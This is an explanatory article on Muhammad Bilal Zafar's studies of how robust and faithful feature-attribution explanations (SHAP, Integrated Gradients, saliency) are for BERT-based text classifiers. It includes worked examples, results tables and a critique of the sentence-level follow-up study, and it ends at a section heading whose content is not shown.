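# Muhammad Bilal Zafar on the robustness and faithfulness of model explanations

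## Importance scores for words, and how such explanations are judged

Muhammad Bilal Zafar is a computer scientist at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany who works on the fairness, explanation and robustness of machine learning models. According to *Bilal Zafar Wants to Make AI Fairer*, a profile from the university's Horst Görtz Institute for IT Security, he did his doctoral research at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems from 2012 to 2018, then worked at the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence, moved to Amazon Web Services in Berlin in 2020, and became a professor in Bochum in April 2024. His research group's web page, *AISOC Team*, lists "lack of faithful explanations" among the weaknesses of current AI models, along with bias and hallucination.

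Three studies that Zafar co-wrote test whether explanations of a language model's output are reliable. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, compared the explanations of nearly identical models. Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, tried scoring whole sentences instead of words. In 2025, Zahra Dehghanighobadi, Asja Fischer and Zafar studied language models that explain their own output by rewriting the input. Both 2021 studies concern a kind of explanation called a feature attribution.

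### What a feature attribution is

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or one of five conditions for a medical abstract. The classifiers in the 2021 studies are neural networks built on BERT, RoBERTa and similar language models. They split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turn each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. From the embeddings, the network computes a score for every label and predicts the label with the highest score. This computation uses millions of learned numbers, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading them about why the network labeled a particular review negative.

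A feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. For a text of $T$ tokens, it consists of $T$ numbers, $\phi_1$ to $\phi_T$. In most versions, positive numbers mark tokens that raised the predicted label's score and negative numbers mark tokens that lowered it. Software usually shows these numbers as coloured highlights on the text. Other kinds of input can be scored in the same way. The features of an image are its pixels, and the features of a loan application are fields such as the amount and length of the loan.

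A separate procedure, not the classifier itself, computes these numbers afterwards by probing the model, and there are many such procedures. An attribution can therefore be wrong about the model it describes.

### SHAP

The best known of these procedures is SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on a rule from game theory. The rule, the Shapley value, divides the winnings of a team among its players. In SHAP the tokens are the players and the model's score is the payout. To find the importance of one token, take some group of the other tokens, measure the model's score with and without the token added, do this for every possible group, and average the differences:

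$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $M$ tokens, $S$ is a group that leaves out token $i$, and $f(S)$ is the model's score when only the tokens in $S$ are present. The term in square brackets is token $i$'s marginal contribution to $S$. The fraction weights that contribution by the share of all orderings of the tokens in which exactly the members of $S$ come before token $i$. The formula therefore averages the change in score from adding token $i$ over every order in which the tokens can be added one at a time.

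Suppose a classifier reads the review "not good", and its score for the label "positive" is 0.5 with no words, 0.9 with "good" alone, 0.4 with "not" alone and 0.2 with both.

| Order of arrival | Change when "good" arrives | Change when "not" arrives |
|---|---|---|
| "good", then "not" | 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 | 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7 |
| "not", then "good" | 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 |
| Average (the SHAP score) | +0.1 | −0.4 |

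The two scores sum to −0.3, the change from 0.5 to 0.2. But one number per word cannot show that the effect of "good" depends on the word next to it. With "not" already in the review, "good" lowers the model's score, even though its SHAP score is slightly positive.

Lundberg and Lee call the summing property local accuracy, and they proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores that combine it with two other properties. The first is that an absent feature gets a score of zero. The second, consistency, is that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its score must not fall. This theorem is a large part of SHAP's appeal. But it assumes $f(S)$ is already defined, and someone must decide what it means for a word to be absent, because a classifier cannot process a text with gaps in it. Zafar and colleagues replaced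 each missing token with a placeholder for unknown vocabulary, and a different placeholder could give different scores.

Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because a text of $T$ tokens has $2^T$ groups, which is more than a billion for 30 tokens. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed KernelSHAP, an approximation that evaluates the model on a sample of the groups and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. They chose the weights so that the regression would recover the exact Shapley values if it used all the groups. With a sample, the scores depend somewhat on which groups it includes.

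KernelSHAP needs no access to a model's internals, which makes it attractive for commercial use. *Amazon SageMaker Clarify* (Hardt, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes how Amazon Web Services put it into Clarify, a tool that helps customers explain their models' predictions. Zafar co-authored the paper, so he was helping to build a product around SHAP in the same year that he published tests of it.

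### Integrated Gradients and its simpler relatives

A second family of methods looks inside the model and uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output would change if an input number changed very slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied plain gradient saliency to image classifiers. This method takes the size of the gradient at the input as the importance score. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) averages the gradients over many copies of the input, each with a little random noise added.

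The gradient can be zero even for an input that determines the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) illustrated this in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so plain saliency gives $x$ no importance, even though $x$ is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0.

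Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a blank input, the baseline, and moves in a straight line to the real one, adding up gradients on the way. For images the baseline can be a black picture. For text it can be an embedding made up of zeros. The score of input number $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

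where $F$ is the model's output, $x$ the real input, $x'$ the baseline, and $\alpha$ the fraction of the journey completed. In words, the score is the distance that number $i$ travels, multiplied by the average gradient along the route. In the one-variable example the distance is 2 and the gradient is 1 for the first half of the route and 0 for the second, so the average is one half and the score is 1, the whole of the change. The scores always add up to the difference between the output at the real input and the output at the baseline. A computer approximates the integral by evaluating the gradient at a limited number of points, and Sundararajan and colleagues put the cost at 20 to 300 calls to the network.

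A token's embedding is a list of numbers, each of which gets its own importance score, so the scores must be combined into one per token. Adding them up preserves the total. Zafar and colleagues mostly treated the scores as a vector and used its length, which is never negative and so shows how much a token mattered but not in which direction.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients each come with a proof that the method is the only one of its type with certain good properties. They can still disagree, even about a simple function. Sundararajan and colleagues used the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of 0 for both and an input of $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$. The output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Integrated Gradients credits the whole rise to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the straight path between them. The Shapley calculation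 gives each number half the credit, because neither raises the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues called a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective", and no fact about the function seems to settle the choice.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and robustness

If proofs do not single out one correct set of scores, people need another way to judge an explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) criticized researchers for conflating two standards, faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful.

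Jacovi and Goldberg described a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The system would help people make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights would indicate a correct answer, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached it. They concluded that neither users' performance nor users' opinion of an explanation can count as evidence that it is faithful. To judge faithfulness, users would have to know already how the model worked, and then they would not need the explanation.

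A faithful explanation can also look wrong. If a classifier has learned to treat exclamation marks as a sign of a bad review, a faithful attribution will highlight them, and many people will think the tool is broken. Smilkov and colleagues faced a similar problem with images. Raw gradients produce speckled maps, and they granted that the speckle might accurately reflect what the network does. They also had a reason to doubt this, because gradients can change sharply between images that look identical to a person. But they then judged SmoothGrad mainly by whether its maps looked more coherent to the human eye, which is a test of plausibility.

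Tests of faithfulness usually work by erasure, which means deleting the tokens with the highest scores and checking whether the prediction changes. But the remaining text may look unlike anything in the training data, and that alone can change the prediction. Other tests also have gaps. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers can only assess it through proxies that may capture different aspects of it. Jacovi and Goldberg expected no method to be strictly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, and called for measuring how faithful a method is.

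Robustness means that an explanation stays the same under changes that should not matter, such as a different random starting point in training. Robustness alone is easy to achieve, since a method that always highlights the first three words of a text is perfectly robust but reveals nothing about the model. A lack of robustness is more informative, though how much it reveals depends on what changed. If the same method gives two different rankings for the same model and text, at least one ranking must be inaccurate. But if the rankings come from two separately trained models, both could be right, because one model may rely on "superb" and the other on "delightful" in the same review.

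Researchers disagree about whether that second case counts against a method. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests rest on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, and they left evaluating that assumption to later work. Sundararajan and colleagues required identical attributions only for functionally equivalent models, meaning models that give the same output on every possible input. Integrated Gradients satisfies this requirement by construction. The guarantee doesn't cover models that merely agree on most of a test set, and Zafar and colleagues found that the top-ranked tokens for such models often differ.

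### What a loan applicant or an auditor needs

Credit decisions show why each standard matters in practice. A credit model's features are the fields of an application, and SHAP scores them the same way it scores words.

In the United States, a lender that turns down an applicant must state the "principal reasons". According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the official commentary on this rule effectively requires faithfulness, because the reasons must "relate only to those factors actually scored". Otherwise, a lender could name a harmless factor when the real reason was a legally protected characteristic. The Court of Justice of the European Union similarly held in February 2025, in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that a company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" in an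 automated credit assessment.

The person also has to be able to use the explanation. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* reports that, under the same judgment, handing over the algorithm is not enough, and that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. Being understandable is different from being convincing, and a convincing explanation can do harm if it is false. An applicant who believes a plausible but false reason may reapply for a smaller loan and be refused again, or drop a complaint she would have won. An auditor who believes it may stop looking for discrimination. Jacovi and Goldberg made a similar point about a judge who trusts the explanation of a model that predicts reoffending, where an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case.

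*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) illustrates the robustness problem with a loan applicant called Alice, based on a German credit dataset. The first run of SHAP attributed her refusal to the credit amount, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan. A second run, on the same model and application, instead highlighted her savings, checking account and credit history. Alice would try to improve her chances quite differently depending on which list she received.

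Auditors also have to deal with lenders regularly updating their models. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) warns that reasons that vary from one recalibration to the next create a compliance risk. Clarify, the Amazon tool, raises an alert when the ranking of features on live data drifts too far from a reference ranking, but this alert is useful only if the ranking is otherwise fairly stable. Drawing more groups of features should in principle reduce the differences between reruns of SHAP, though it takes more computing time. It does not reduce differences caused by retraining the model.

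## The 2021 tests: near-identical classifiers with different explanations

Training a neural network starts from random numbers, so training the same text classifier twice on the same data produces two slightly different networks. Zafar and colleagues tested whether their explanations also differ. They compared the explanations from pairs of classifiers that gave the same label to the same text, and from a trained classifier and a copy whose final layers they had filled with random numbers. Zafar, Michele Donini, Cédric Archambeau, Sanjiv Das and Krishnaram Kenthapadi did the work at Amazon with Dylan Slack of the University of California, Irvine, who was then an intern there.

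### The classifiers and the two measures

The team used four datasets: 4,846 financial news headlines (FPB), 9,613 sentences from film reviews (SST2), 50,000 full-length film reviews (IMDB) and 397,907 short biographies (Bios). The biography classifiers predicted the person's profession from 28 options. The others labeled each text as positive or negative, with "neutral" as a third option for the headlines.

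Each classifier consisted of a pretrained encoder and two new classification layers on top of it, which compute the label scores. The encoder already turns tokens into useful embeddings because it was trained on large amounts of general text. The team used BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller "distilled" version of each as encoders. They trained the new layers from scratch and adjusted at most the last two layers of the encoder. The 16 combinations of dataset and encoder reached 82 to 95% accuracy. For each combination, the team explained about 1,000 test texts with plain saliency, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP, and added random scores as a baseline.

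Their first measure, infidelity, is the percentage of tokens that must be removed, in order from most to least important, before the predicted label changes. If the prediction for a 20-token review changes from positive to negative once the four top-ranked tokens are removed, infidelity is 20%. Lower is better. For BERT on SST2, infidelity averaged 22% for SHAP, 38% for Integrated Gradients, 46% for SmoothGrad, 50% for saliency and 61% for random scores. SHAP had the lowest infidelity in all 16 cases.

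The infidelity test may have favored SHAP, though, because it removed tokens by inserting the same placeholder that the team's version of SHAP used to compute its scores. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared three attribution methods on a BERT classifier and could make any of them come out best by changing how the test removed words.

The second measure, Jaccard@25%, compares two explanations of the same text. It takes the top quarter of tokens from each, $A$ and $B$, and divides the number of shared tokens by the number of tokens in either set:

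$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

One SST2 sentence begins "at heart the movie is a deftly wrought suspense yarn" and then describes the film's subtler touches as coloring rather than substance. Two BERT classifiers both labeled it positive. The six tokens with the highest saliency were "substance", "rather", "at", "yarn", "coloring" and "movie" for one classifier, and "heart", "def", "##tly", "suspense", "at" and "yarn" for the other ("def" and "##tly" are the two pieces of "deftly"). Only "at" and "yarn" appear in both sets, an overlap of two out of ten distinct tokens, or 20%.

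Overlap scores are easy to misread because the scale isn't linear. In a text of 100 tokens, two random sets of 25 would share about 6 of the 44 distinct tokens they contain, an overlap of 14%. An overlap of 65% means about 79% of the top tokens are the same.

### Results for retrained and untrained models

In the different initializations test, the team trained each classifier again with new random starting values in the classification layers. The two versions agreed on 88 to 98% of test labels, and the team compared explanations only where they agreed. In the untrained model test, the team randomized the original classifier's classification layers without further training. The table gives the mean overlap with the original classifier's explanations across the 16 cases.

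| Method | Overlap with retrained model (%) | Overlap with untrained model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 56 | 50 |
| SHAP | 65 | 29 |

If a reader sees six highlighted tokens, an overlap of 65% means that retraining typically replaces one or two of them. The overlap varied widely around the averages. For Integrated Gradients, it ranged from 35% (RoBERTa on headlines) to 82% (DistilBERT on IMDB).

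The right-hand column is more surprising. If attributions mainly reflect what a classifier has learned, they should overlap much more between two trained classifiers than between a trained and an untrained one. Only SHAP clearly showed this. For saliency, the two overlaps were within 10 points of each other in 14 of the 16 cases, compared with 12 for SmoothGrad, 7 for Integrated Gradients and none for SHAP. The counts were similar for the top 10% of tokens. SHAP showed the opposite pattern in one case, RoBERTa on IMDB, where the overlap was 50% with the retrained model and 85% with the untrained one, which put every review in the same class.

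One headline reported that Nokia shares were "down 50 percent from the start of the year". Saliency picked the same eight tokens for the trained and the untrained model, including "down", "friday", a comma and a full stop. The method may account for some of these choices. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) reports that attributions can systematically favor certain words and positions, and that the attribution method, the type of model and the random seed can contribute to this bias.

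The team also measured infidelity on the untrained models. For BERT on SST2, SHAP scored 26%, against 49% for random scores and 22% for SHAP on the trained model. In 10 of the 16 cases, SHAP scored better on the untrained model than on the trained one. The methods generally beat random scores, but on the untrained RoBERTa model for IMDB, every method scored 99 or 100% because the label almost never changed. Saliency and SmoothGrad also did slightly worse than random scores for BERT on headlines, as did Integrated Gradients for BERT on IMDB.

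Zafar and colleagues counted these results as a failure of the attribution methods, which seems too harsh. A network with random final layers still computes something, some tokens influence its output more than others, and a faithful method should find them. The results are a better argument against judging an explanation by its infidelity score alone. SHAP's infidelity was 22% for the trained classifier and 26% for one with random final layers, so the 22% is weak evidence that SHAP revealed what the trained classifier had learned about film reviews. Random attribution scores also had lower infidelity on the untrained BERT model than on the trained one (49% against 61%), so the untrained model's label was easier to flip. This is why Zafar and colleagues want researchers to report the score on an untrained model as a baseline.

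### How untrained was the untrained model?

The untrained model test adapts an earlier one for image classifiers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomized networks layer by layer, starting from the output, and checked whether the highlighted pixels changed. The pixels highlighted by plain gradients changed, but those highlighted by Guided Backpropagation hardly did, even when the whole network was random. Adebayo and colleagues compared such methods to an edge detector, which produces convincing outlines of a bird without using a classifier.

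Their results for Integrated Gradients depended on whether they kept the signs of the scores. The ranking of pixels stayed similar after randomization when they dropped the signs, but when they kept them, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. Zafar and colleagues used unsigned scores for all three gradient methods because signed scores gave worse infidelity in nearly every case. SHAP scores have signs, so SHAP's success at distinguishing trained from untrained models may be partly due to the signs.

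A further complication is that the untrained models had kept the encoder, which already held a lot of useful information. On SST2, where always giving the same label would be right about half the time, their accuracies were 21, 22, 30 and 80%. Swapping the two labels would turn an accuracy of 21% into 79%, so these networks could separate positive from negative sentences fairly well, though three of the four attached the labels the wrong way round. Training had probably already adjusted the last encoder layers to the task.

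*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) explains why this affects the test. If the lower layers ignore part of the input, the upper layers can't respond to it, whether they are trained or random. A faithful explanation must give that part a low score in both cases, so some overlap is correct. A method that produces random noise would show very little overlap and appear to do well. Binder and colleagues concluded that such tests can show whether randomization has any effect on an explanation but can't rank the methods that pass. Their experiments used image networks, but the argument about lower layers applies equally to a text encoder.

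The choice of task can also mislead. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) pointed out that when a picture contains a single digit, a random network may highlight that digit, just as a correct map for the trained network would. They built a task from pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, in which only one photograph determined the label. The maps for a trained network then highlighted the espresso alone, while those for a random network highlighted both. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed this one. A 19-word review poses a similar problem to the single digit because it contains few words for any network to respond to.

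The overlap figures for untrained models also rest on fewer than 1,000 texts per case, because the team compared only texts that both models labeled the same way. On the biographies, the trained models were right 86% of the time and the untrained ones at most 3%, so they could have agreed on no more than about 17% of texts. Overall, the similarity between trained and untrained models is weak evidence against the gradient methods. Zafar and colleagues suggested randomizing the encoder as a next step.

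### What it means when two models get different explanations

The different initializations test doesn't have this problem, since both models are fully trained. Zafar and colleagues presented it as a practical version of implementation invariance, the requirement that functionally equivalent models get identical attributions. They called their paired models "almost functionally equivalent" because their predicted labels mostly matched. But the models were not strictly equivalent, which would require the same output on every input.

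Strictly equivalent models always get identical scores from Integrated Gradients, and from SHAP if it is calculated exactly rather than by sampling. If Integrated Gradients gives two models different scores, the models must therefore differ on some inputs. These may be inputs that a test set doesn't contain, such as the texts with blanked-out tokens that SHAP uses or the blends of text and baseline that Integrated Gradients uses. The models may also differ on the test texts while predicting the same label, since one can assign a 51% probability to a review being positive and the other 99%.

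Two correct explanations can conflict. Suppose "superb" and "delightful" always occur together in a collection of reviews, and only in positive ones. Three models could learn different rules and all classify every review correctly. The table shows their SHAP scores for a review that contains both words, where each model outputs 1 for positive and 0 for negative.

| Model | Rule for "positive" | Score of "superb" | Score of "delightful" | Label for "a superb film" |
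|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | contains "superb" | 1 | 0 | positive |
| B | contains "delightful" | 0 | 1 | negative |
| C | contains either word | 0.5 | 0.5 | positive |

Each score accurately describes its own model. The models classify "a superb film" differently, but the collection contains no such review, so no accuracy test on the collection would reveal the difference.

A favorable review usually contains several words of praise, and Zafar and colleagues suggested this redundancy as one possible cause of their results. They also suggested that removing tokens produces unnatural inputs. Earlier research had found that networks can remain highly confident after most of a text is removed.

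Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are correlated, no ranking can at once be faithful to each model, stay stable under retraining and order every pair of features. For two interchangeable features, retraining reverses the order half the time. The proof concerns importance across a whole dataset, not in single texts, but the same difficulty arises with "superb" and "delightful". Caraker and colleagues stressed that their result is "not a criticism of SHAP", which correctly computes the scores for each model.

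### Is the attribution method at fault?

The main objection to blaming the explanation method comes from Ju and colleagues, who argued that attributions may change because the model's reasoning has changed. They were writing about tests that compare similar inputs to one model, but the objection also applies to retrained models. The same label is weak evidence of the same reasoning, because two models that guess at random between two labels will agree half the time.

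Ju and colleagues backed this up with a classifier whose reasoning they could partly observe, because it first selected about 20% of the words in an SST2 sentence and then chose a label from those words alone. They searched for rewordings that kept the meaning and the label but changed the selection. For 32% of the sentences, altering about 10% of the words produced a version in which the classifier selected none of the same words. Attackers can use the same weakness to mislead people by making small rewordings that change the attribution but not the label.

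Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, provide more direct evidence on retraining. They fine-tuned 200 models per task that differed only in the random seed, then explained them with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that always gives the same scores for the same model and text. In one task, ten-word sentences differed only in whether they contained "John" or "James". The models' explanations were almost identical and highlighted the name. When the researchers replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class, the average correlation for that class fell to about 0.7. So explanations can stay nearly the same after retraining when a model has only one word to rely on. The researchers didn't test the four methods from 2021, but their result fits the view that much of the disagreement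 comes from the models.

None of this helps a person who sees only the label and the explanation. Zafar and colleagues worried that two users could get different reasons for the same text, and asked how far someone could act on such reasons when deciding whether to invest in a financial product.

In *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022) measured how often near-identical models give different explanations for credit and insurance decisions. For each of three datasets, they trained 100 models that differed only in the random seed. They used the same sampled groups of features for every model, so sampling noise could not cause disagreement. With a KernelSHAP-style method, two models gave different sets of top three reasons in 36 to 51% of comparisons, counting a change of direction as a difference. On the two credit datasets,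 there was about a 10% chance that one of the top five reasons counted for the applicant under one model and against them under the other. For car insurance, the chance was below 1%. On two of the three datasets, differences in the risk that models predicted for an applicant barely helped predict differences in the reasons, so a lender couldn't find the affected applicants by looking for uncertain predictions.

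Brunet and colleagues accepted both that differing explanations may result from high fidelity and that they are still troubling for the people who receive them. This seems right, so the 2021 result doesn't show that the methods are unfaithful. It does rule out reading an attribution as a fact about the text, or about film reviews in general. The scores describe one trained network, and a company that replaces the network should expect some of the reasons to change.

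*Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) proposes combining several models as a remedy. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 models and reporting a tie between interchangeable features. The averages are more stable, but they can be wrong about the model that made the decision. For example, averaging models A and B from the table gives each word 0.5, which is true of neither model. A lender that must state the factors its model scored could use such an average only if the whole group of models made the decision.

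### Larger language models

The classifiers from 2021 are small by current standards. BERT has 110 million parameters, while the models in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) have up to 70 billion. Zhang and colleagues scored each word by deleting it and measuring the change in the model's confidence. They then altered the text by adding typos, deleting or shuffling words, or paraphrasing, and checked whether the top-ranked word was still the same. It changed in 47% of cases for BERT and RoBERTa, but in only 12.5% for four larger models from the Qwen and Llama families, and in 8% for the largest. The gap remained when they counted only texts whose label had stayed the same.

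The larger models also have a different architecture, so Zhang and colleagues couldn't tell whether size or architecture made the difference. They warned that an explanation can be stable and still misleading. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) reports less encouraging results from a much smaller test of three large models, with only ten prompts each. The overlaps between the important tokens before and after a tiny change to the prompt were 0.62, 0.45 and 0.44.

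Both studies changed the input but not the model, so they don't show whether two separately trained large models would get the same explanation. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) compared separate training runs of speech classifiers. The classifiers agreed on the vast majority of recordings, but agreement between their attributions was generally low.

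## The follow-up study: scoring sentences instead of words

In *More Than Words* (December 2021), Zafar and colleagues tested whether scoring whole sentences gives more stable explanations than scoring words. If redundant words make token rankings unstable, scoring sentences may help, since a text has far fewer sentences than words. They also expected sentences to be easier to read, because highlighted words lose their context and are scattered across the text. Zafar and Philipp Schmidt contributed equally to the paper, which they wrote with Felix Biessmann and four members of the earlier team, Donini, Archambeau, Das and Kenthapadi.

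### Two ways to score a sentence

One way to score a sentence is to score every token and add up the scores within the sentence. This only makes sense for methods whose scores add up to the model's output, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and not for plain saliency or SmoothGrad. The other way is to run SHAP with sentences as the features. SHAP then removes and restores whole sentences, so no sentence is left with words missing.

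Token-level and sentence-level SHAP can disagree about the same text. Suppose a model outputs 1 if three particular words are all present and 0 otherwise, and two of the words are in the first sentence and one is in the second. Token-level SHAP gives each word a third of the credit, so the first sentence gets 2/3 and the second gets 1/3. Sentence-level SHAP gives each sentence 1/2, because the model outputs 1 only when both sentences are present.

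### Robustness

The team repeated its two earlier tests on film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles. The Wikipedia classifiers labeled articles as promotional or neutral in tone. The table shows the overlap between two models' sentence-level explanations minus the overlap between their token-level explanations, with SHAP run directly on sentences. Each cell lists the median differences, in percentage points, for BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa.

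| Dataset | Average sentences per text | Retrained model (higher is better) | Untrained model (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 10 | +20, +5, +14, +22 | −17, +14, −16, −11 |
| Medical abstracts | 8 | +15, +11, +9, +17 | −5, +2, −14, −17 |
| Wikipedia articles | 117 | −25, −19, −25, −4 | −23, −16, −44, −6 |

Sentences did better than tokens in 8 of 12 cases on the different initializations test and in 10 of 12 on the untrained model test, but they did better on both in only 6 cases. On Wikipedia, sentence rankings overlapped less than token rankings whichever models the team compared. Less overlap is the better result on the untrained model test, but here it looks more like general instability than sensitivity to what the model has learned.

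Short lists also distort the comparison because they overlap more by chance. If a text has four sentences, the top quarter is one sentence, and two unrelated rankings will have an average overlap of 25%, compared with about 14% for long token lists. This could explain part of the sentences' gain on the first test, but not the gain on the second, where a higher chance overlap would count against them.

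Using medians creates a different problem for the second test. With eight sentences, the top quarter is two sentences, so the overlap can only be 0, 33 or 100%. Two unrelated rankings share neither sentence 54% of the time, so their median overlap is 0, while for long token lists it stays near 14%. Sentences would therefore appear to do about 14 points better even if the rankings were unrelated, which is close to the 11 to 17 points that three of the four encoders showed on film reviews. Having only three possible values can also exaggerate agreement. For BERT on film reviews, the top sentences were identical after retraining in 53% of cases, so the median was 100%.

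Adding up SHAP's token scores gave the same tally, 8 of 12 and 10 of 12. With Integrated Gradients, scoring sentences helped only on the first test, where it did better in 7 cases and tied in one. On the second test it did worse in 10 of 12. Sentence length may be one reason, since a longer sentence has more token scores to add up, whether or not the model is trained. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes a version that averages the token scores instead, which would remove most of this effect.

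### Running SHAP twice on the same text

The most convincing result is that SHAP's sentence rankings vary less between runs than its token rankings. Zafar and colleagues ran SHAP ten times on the same model and text and measured how much the top quarters of the rankings overlapped. The overlap was 12 to 67 points higher for sentences than for tokens across all datasets and encoders, for both trained and untrained models.

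The likely reason is the number of subsets that SHAP has to sample. The team allowed $2M + 2^{11}$ samples for a text with $M$ features. A text of 11 sentences has $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ subsets, so the limit of 2,070 samples is enough to try them all. A text of 200 tokens has about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ subsets, so 2,448 samples cover only a tiny fraction of them, and each run draws different ones. According to *RelShap* (2026), KernelSHAP tries every subset instead of sampling when the limit is high enough. The 2021 study used another library, Captum, which may still have sampled at random, but with so few subsets to draw from, the runs would have had many in common.

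Two further results fit this explanation. The gain was 62 to 67 points on film reviews but only 12 to 36 on Wikipedia articles, where even the first 512 tokens, the most that BERT can process at once, contain roughly 20 sentences and so about a million subsets. When the team added up token scores for each sentence instead of running SHAP on sentences, the gain mostly disappeared, and sentences did worse than tokens in 8 of 12 cases for the trained models. So the improvement comes from giving SHAP fewer features, and displaying token scores sentence by sentence won't produce it.

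Scores can still vary between runs when there are few features. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* includes a credit dataset with ten features, and the budget covered all 1,024 subsets. For one neural model, the top-ranked feature still differed between two runs in 43% of comparisons. That version of SHAP fills in missing features with values from randomly drawn records, which changed from run to run. Zafar and colleagues avoided this by always using the same placeholder.

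The rerun figures also raise doubts about the earlier retraining results. An overlap can't exceed 100%, so a gain of 62 points for BERT on film reviews means that for at least half of the reviews, token rankings from the same model typically overlapped by 38% or less. Yet Zafar and colleagues had reported an average overlap of 68% between two separately trained BERT models on film reviews, even though retraining should add differences. The retraining test may have used the same random subsets for both models, which could explain the higher overlap. If so, a user who reran SHAP after a model update would see more of the explanation change than that test suggests.

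### The labeling study

To test whether the explanations also help people, the team asked crowd workers on the platform Toloka to label film reviews as positive or negative, or Wikipedia articles as promotional or neutral. Each person labeled 50 texts and saw either no highlights, highlighted words or highlighted sentences. The highlights came from explanations of a BERT classifier and covered 10% of the text.

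| Highlights | Film reviews: accuracy | Film reviews: minutes for 50 texts | Wikipedia: accuracy | Wikipedia: minutes for 50 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 35 | 0.62 | 38 |
| Tokens | 0.80 | 35 | 0.61 | 52 |
| Sentences | 0.84 | 35 | 0.65 | 34 |

Zafar and colleagues concluded that sentences lead to "significantly better human intelligibility" than tokens, but their own tests of accuracy don't support the word "significantly". They made three pairwise comparisons per dataset and so lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.017. The comparison of sentences with tokens missed that threshold for both film reviews (p = 0.03) and Wikipedia (p = 0.10). On Wikipedia, even the overall test across the three groups was not significant (p = 0.19).

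The evidence is probably weaker than these p-values imply. The sample sizes, 2,150 for film reviews and 1,950 for Wikipedia, count labels rather than people. At 50 labels per survey, they correspond to about 43 and 39 completed surveys. Some people are better at the task than others, so 50 labels from one person carry less information than 50 labels from 50 people, but the tests treat them as equivalent. The time saved on Wikipedia, 18 minutes between sentences and tokens, is also uncertain, because completion times had standard deviations of 19 to 27 minutes and each group had only 12 to 15 surveys.

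On film reviews, both kinds of highlighting lowered accuracy. The three-point drop with sentence highlights could be due to chance, but the overall difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.001). Accuracy was lowest with token highlights. The team suggested that highlights help only when a task is difficult. Highlights may also draw attention away from the rest of the text. In *HoT* (2025), people checked a language model's answers about 25% faster when the model had highlighted key facts, but they were also more likely to believe the answers. They judged 84% of the correct answers accurately but only 55% of the wrong ones.

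The study did not always test whole sentences, either, because the team cut short any highlighted sentence that exceeded 10% of the text. In a review of ten sentences, that must have happened often. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a later study of fake reviews, participants wanted more selective highlights and notes on why the marked words mattered. Neither version in the 2021 study included such notes.

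### When automatic and human measures disagree

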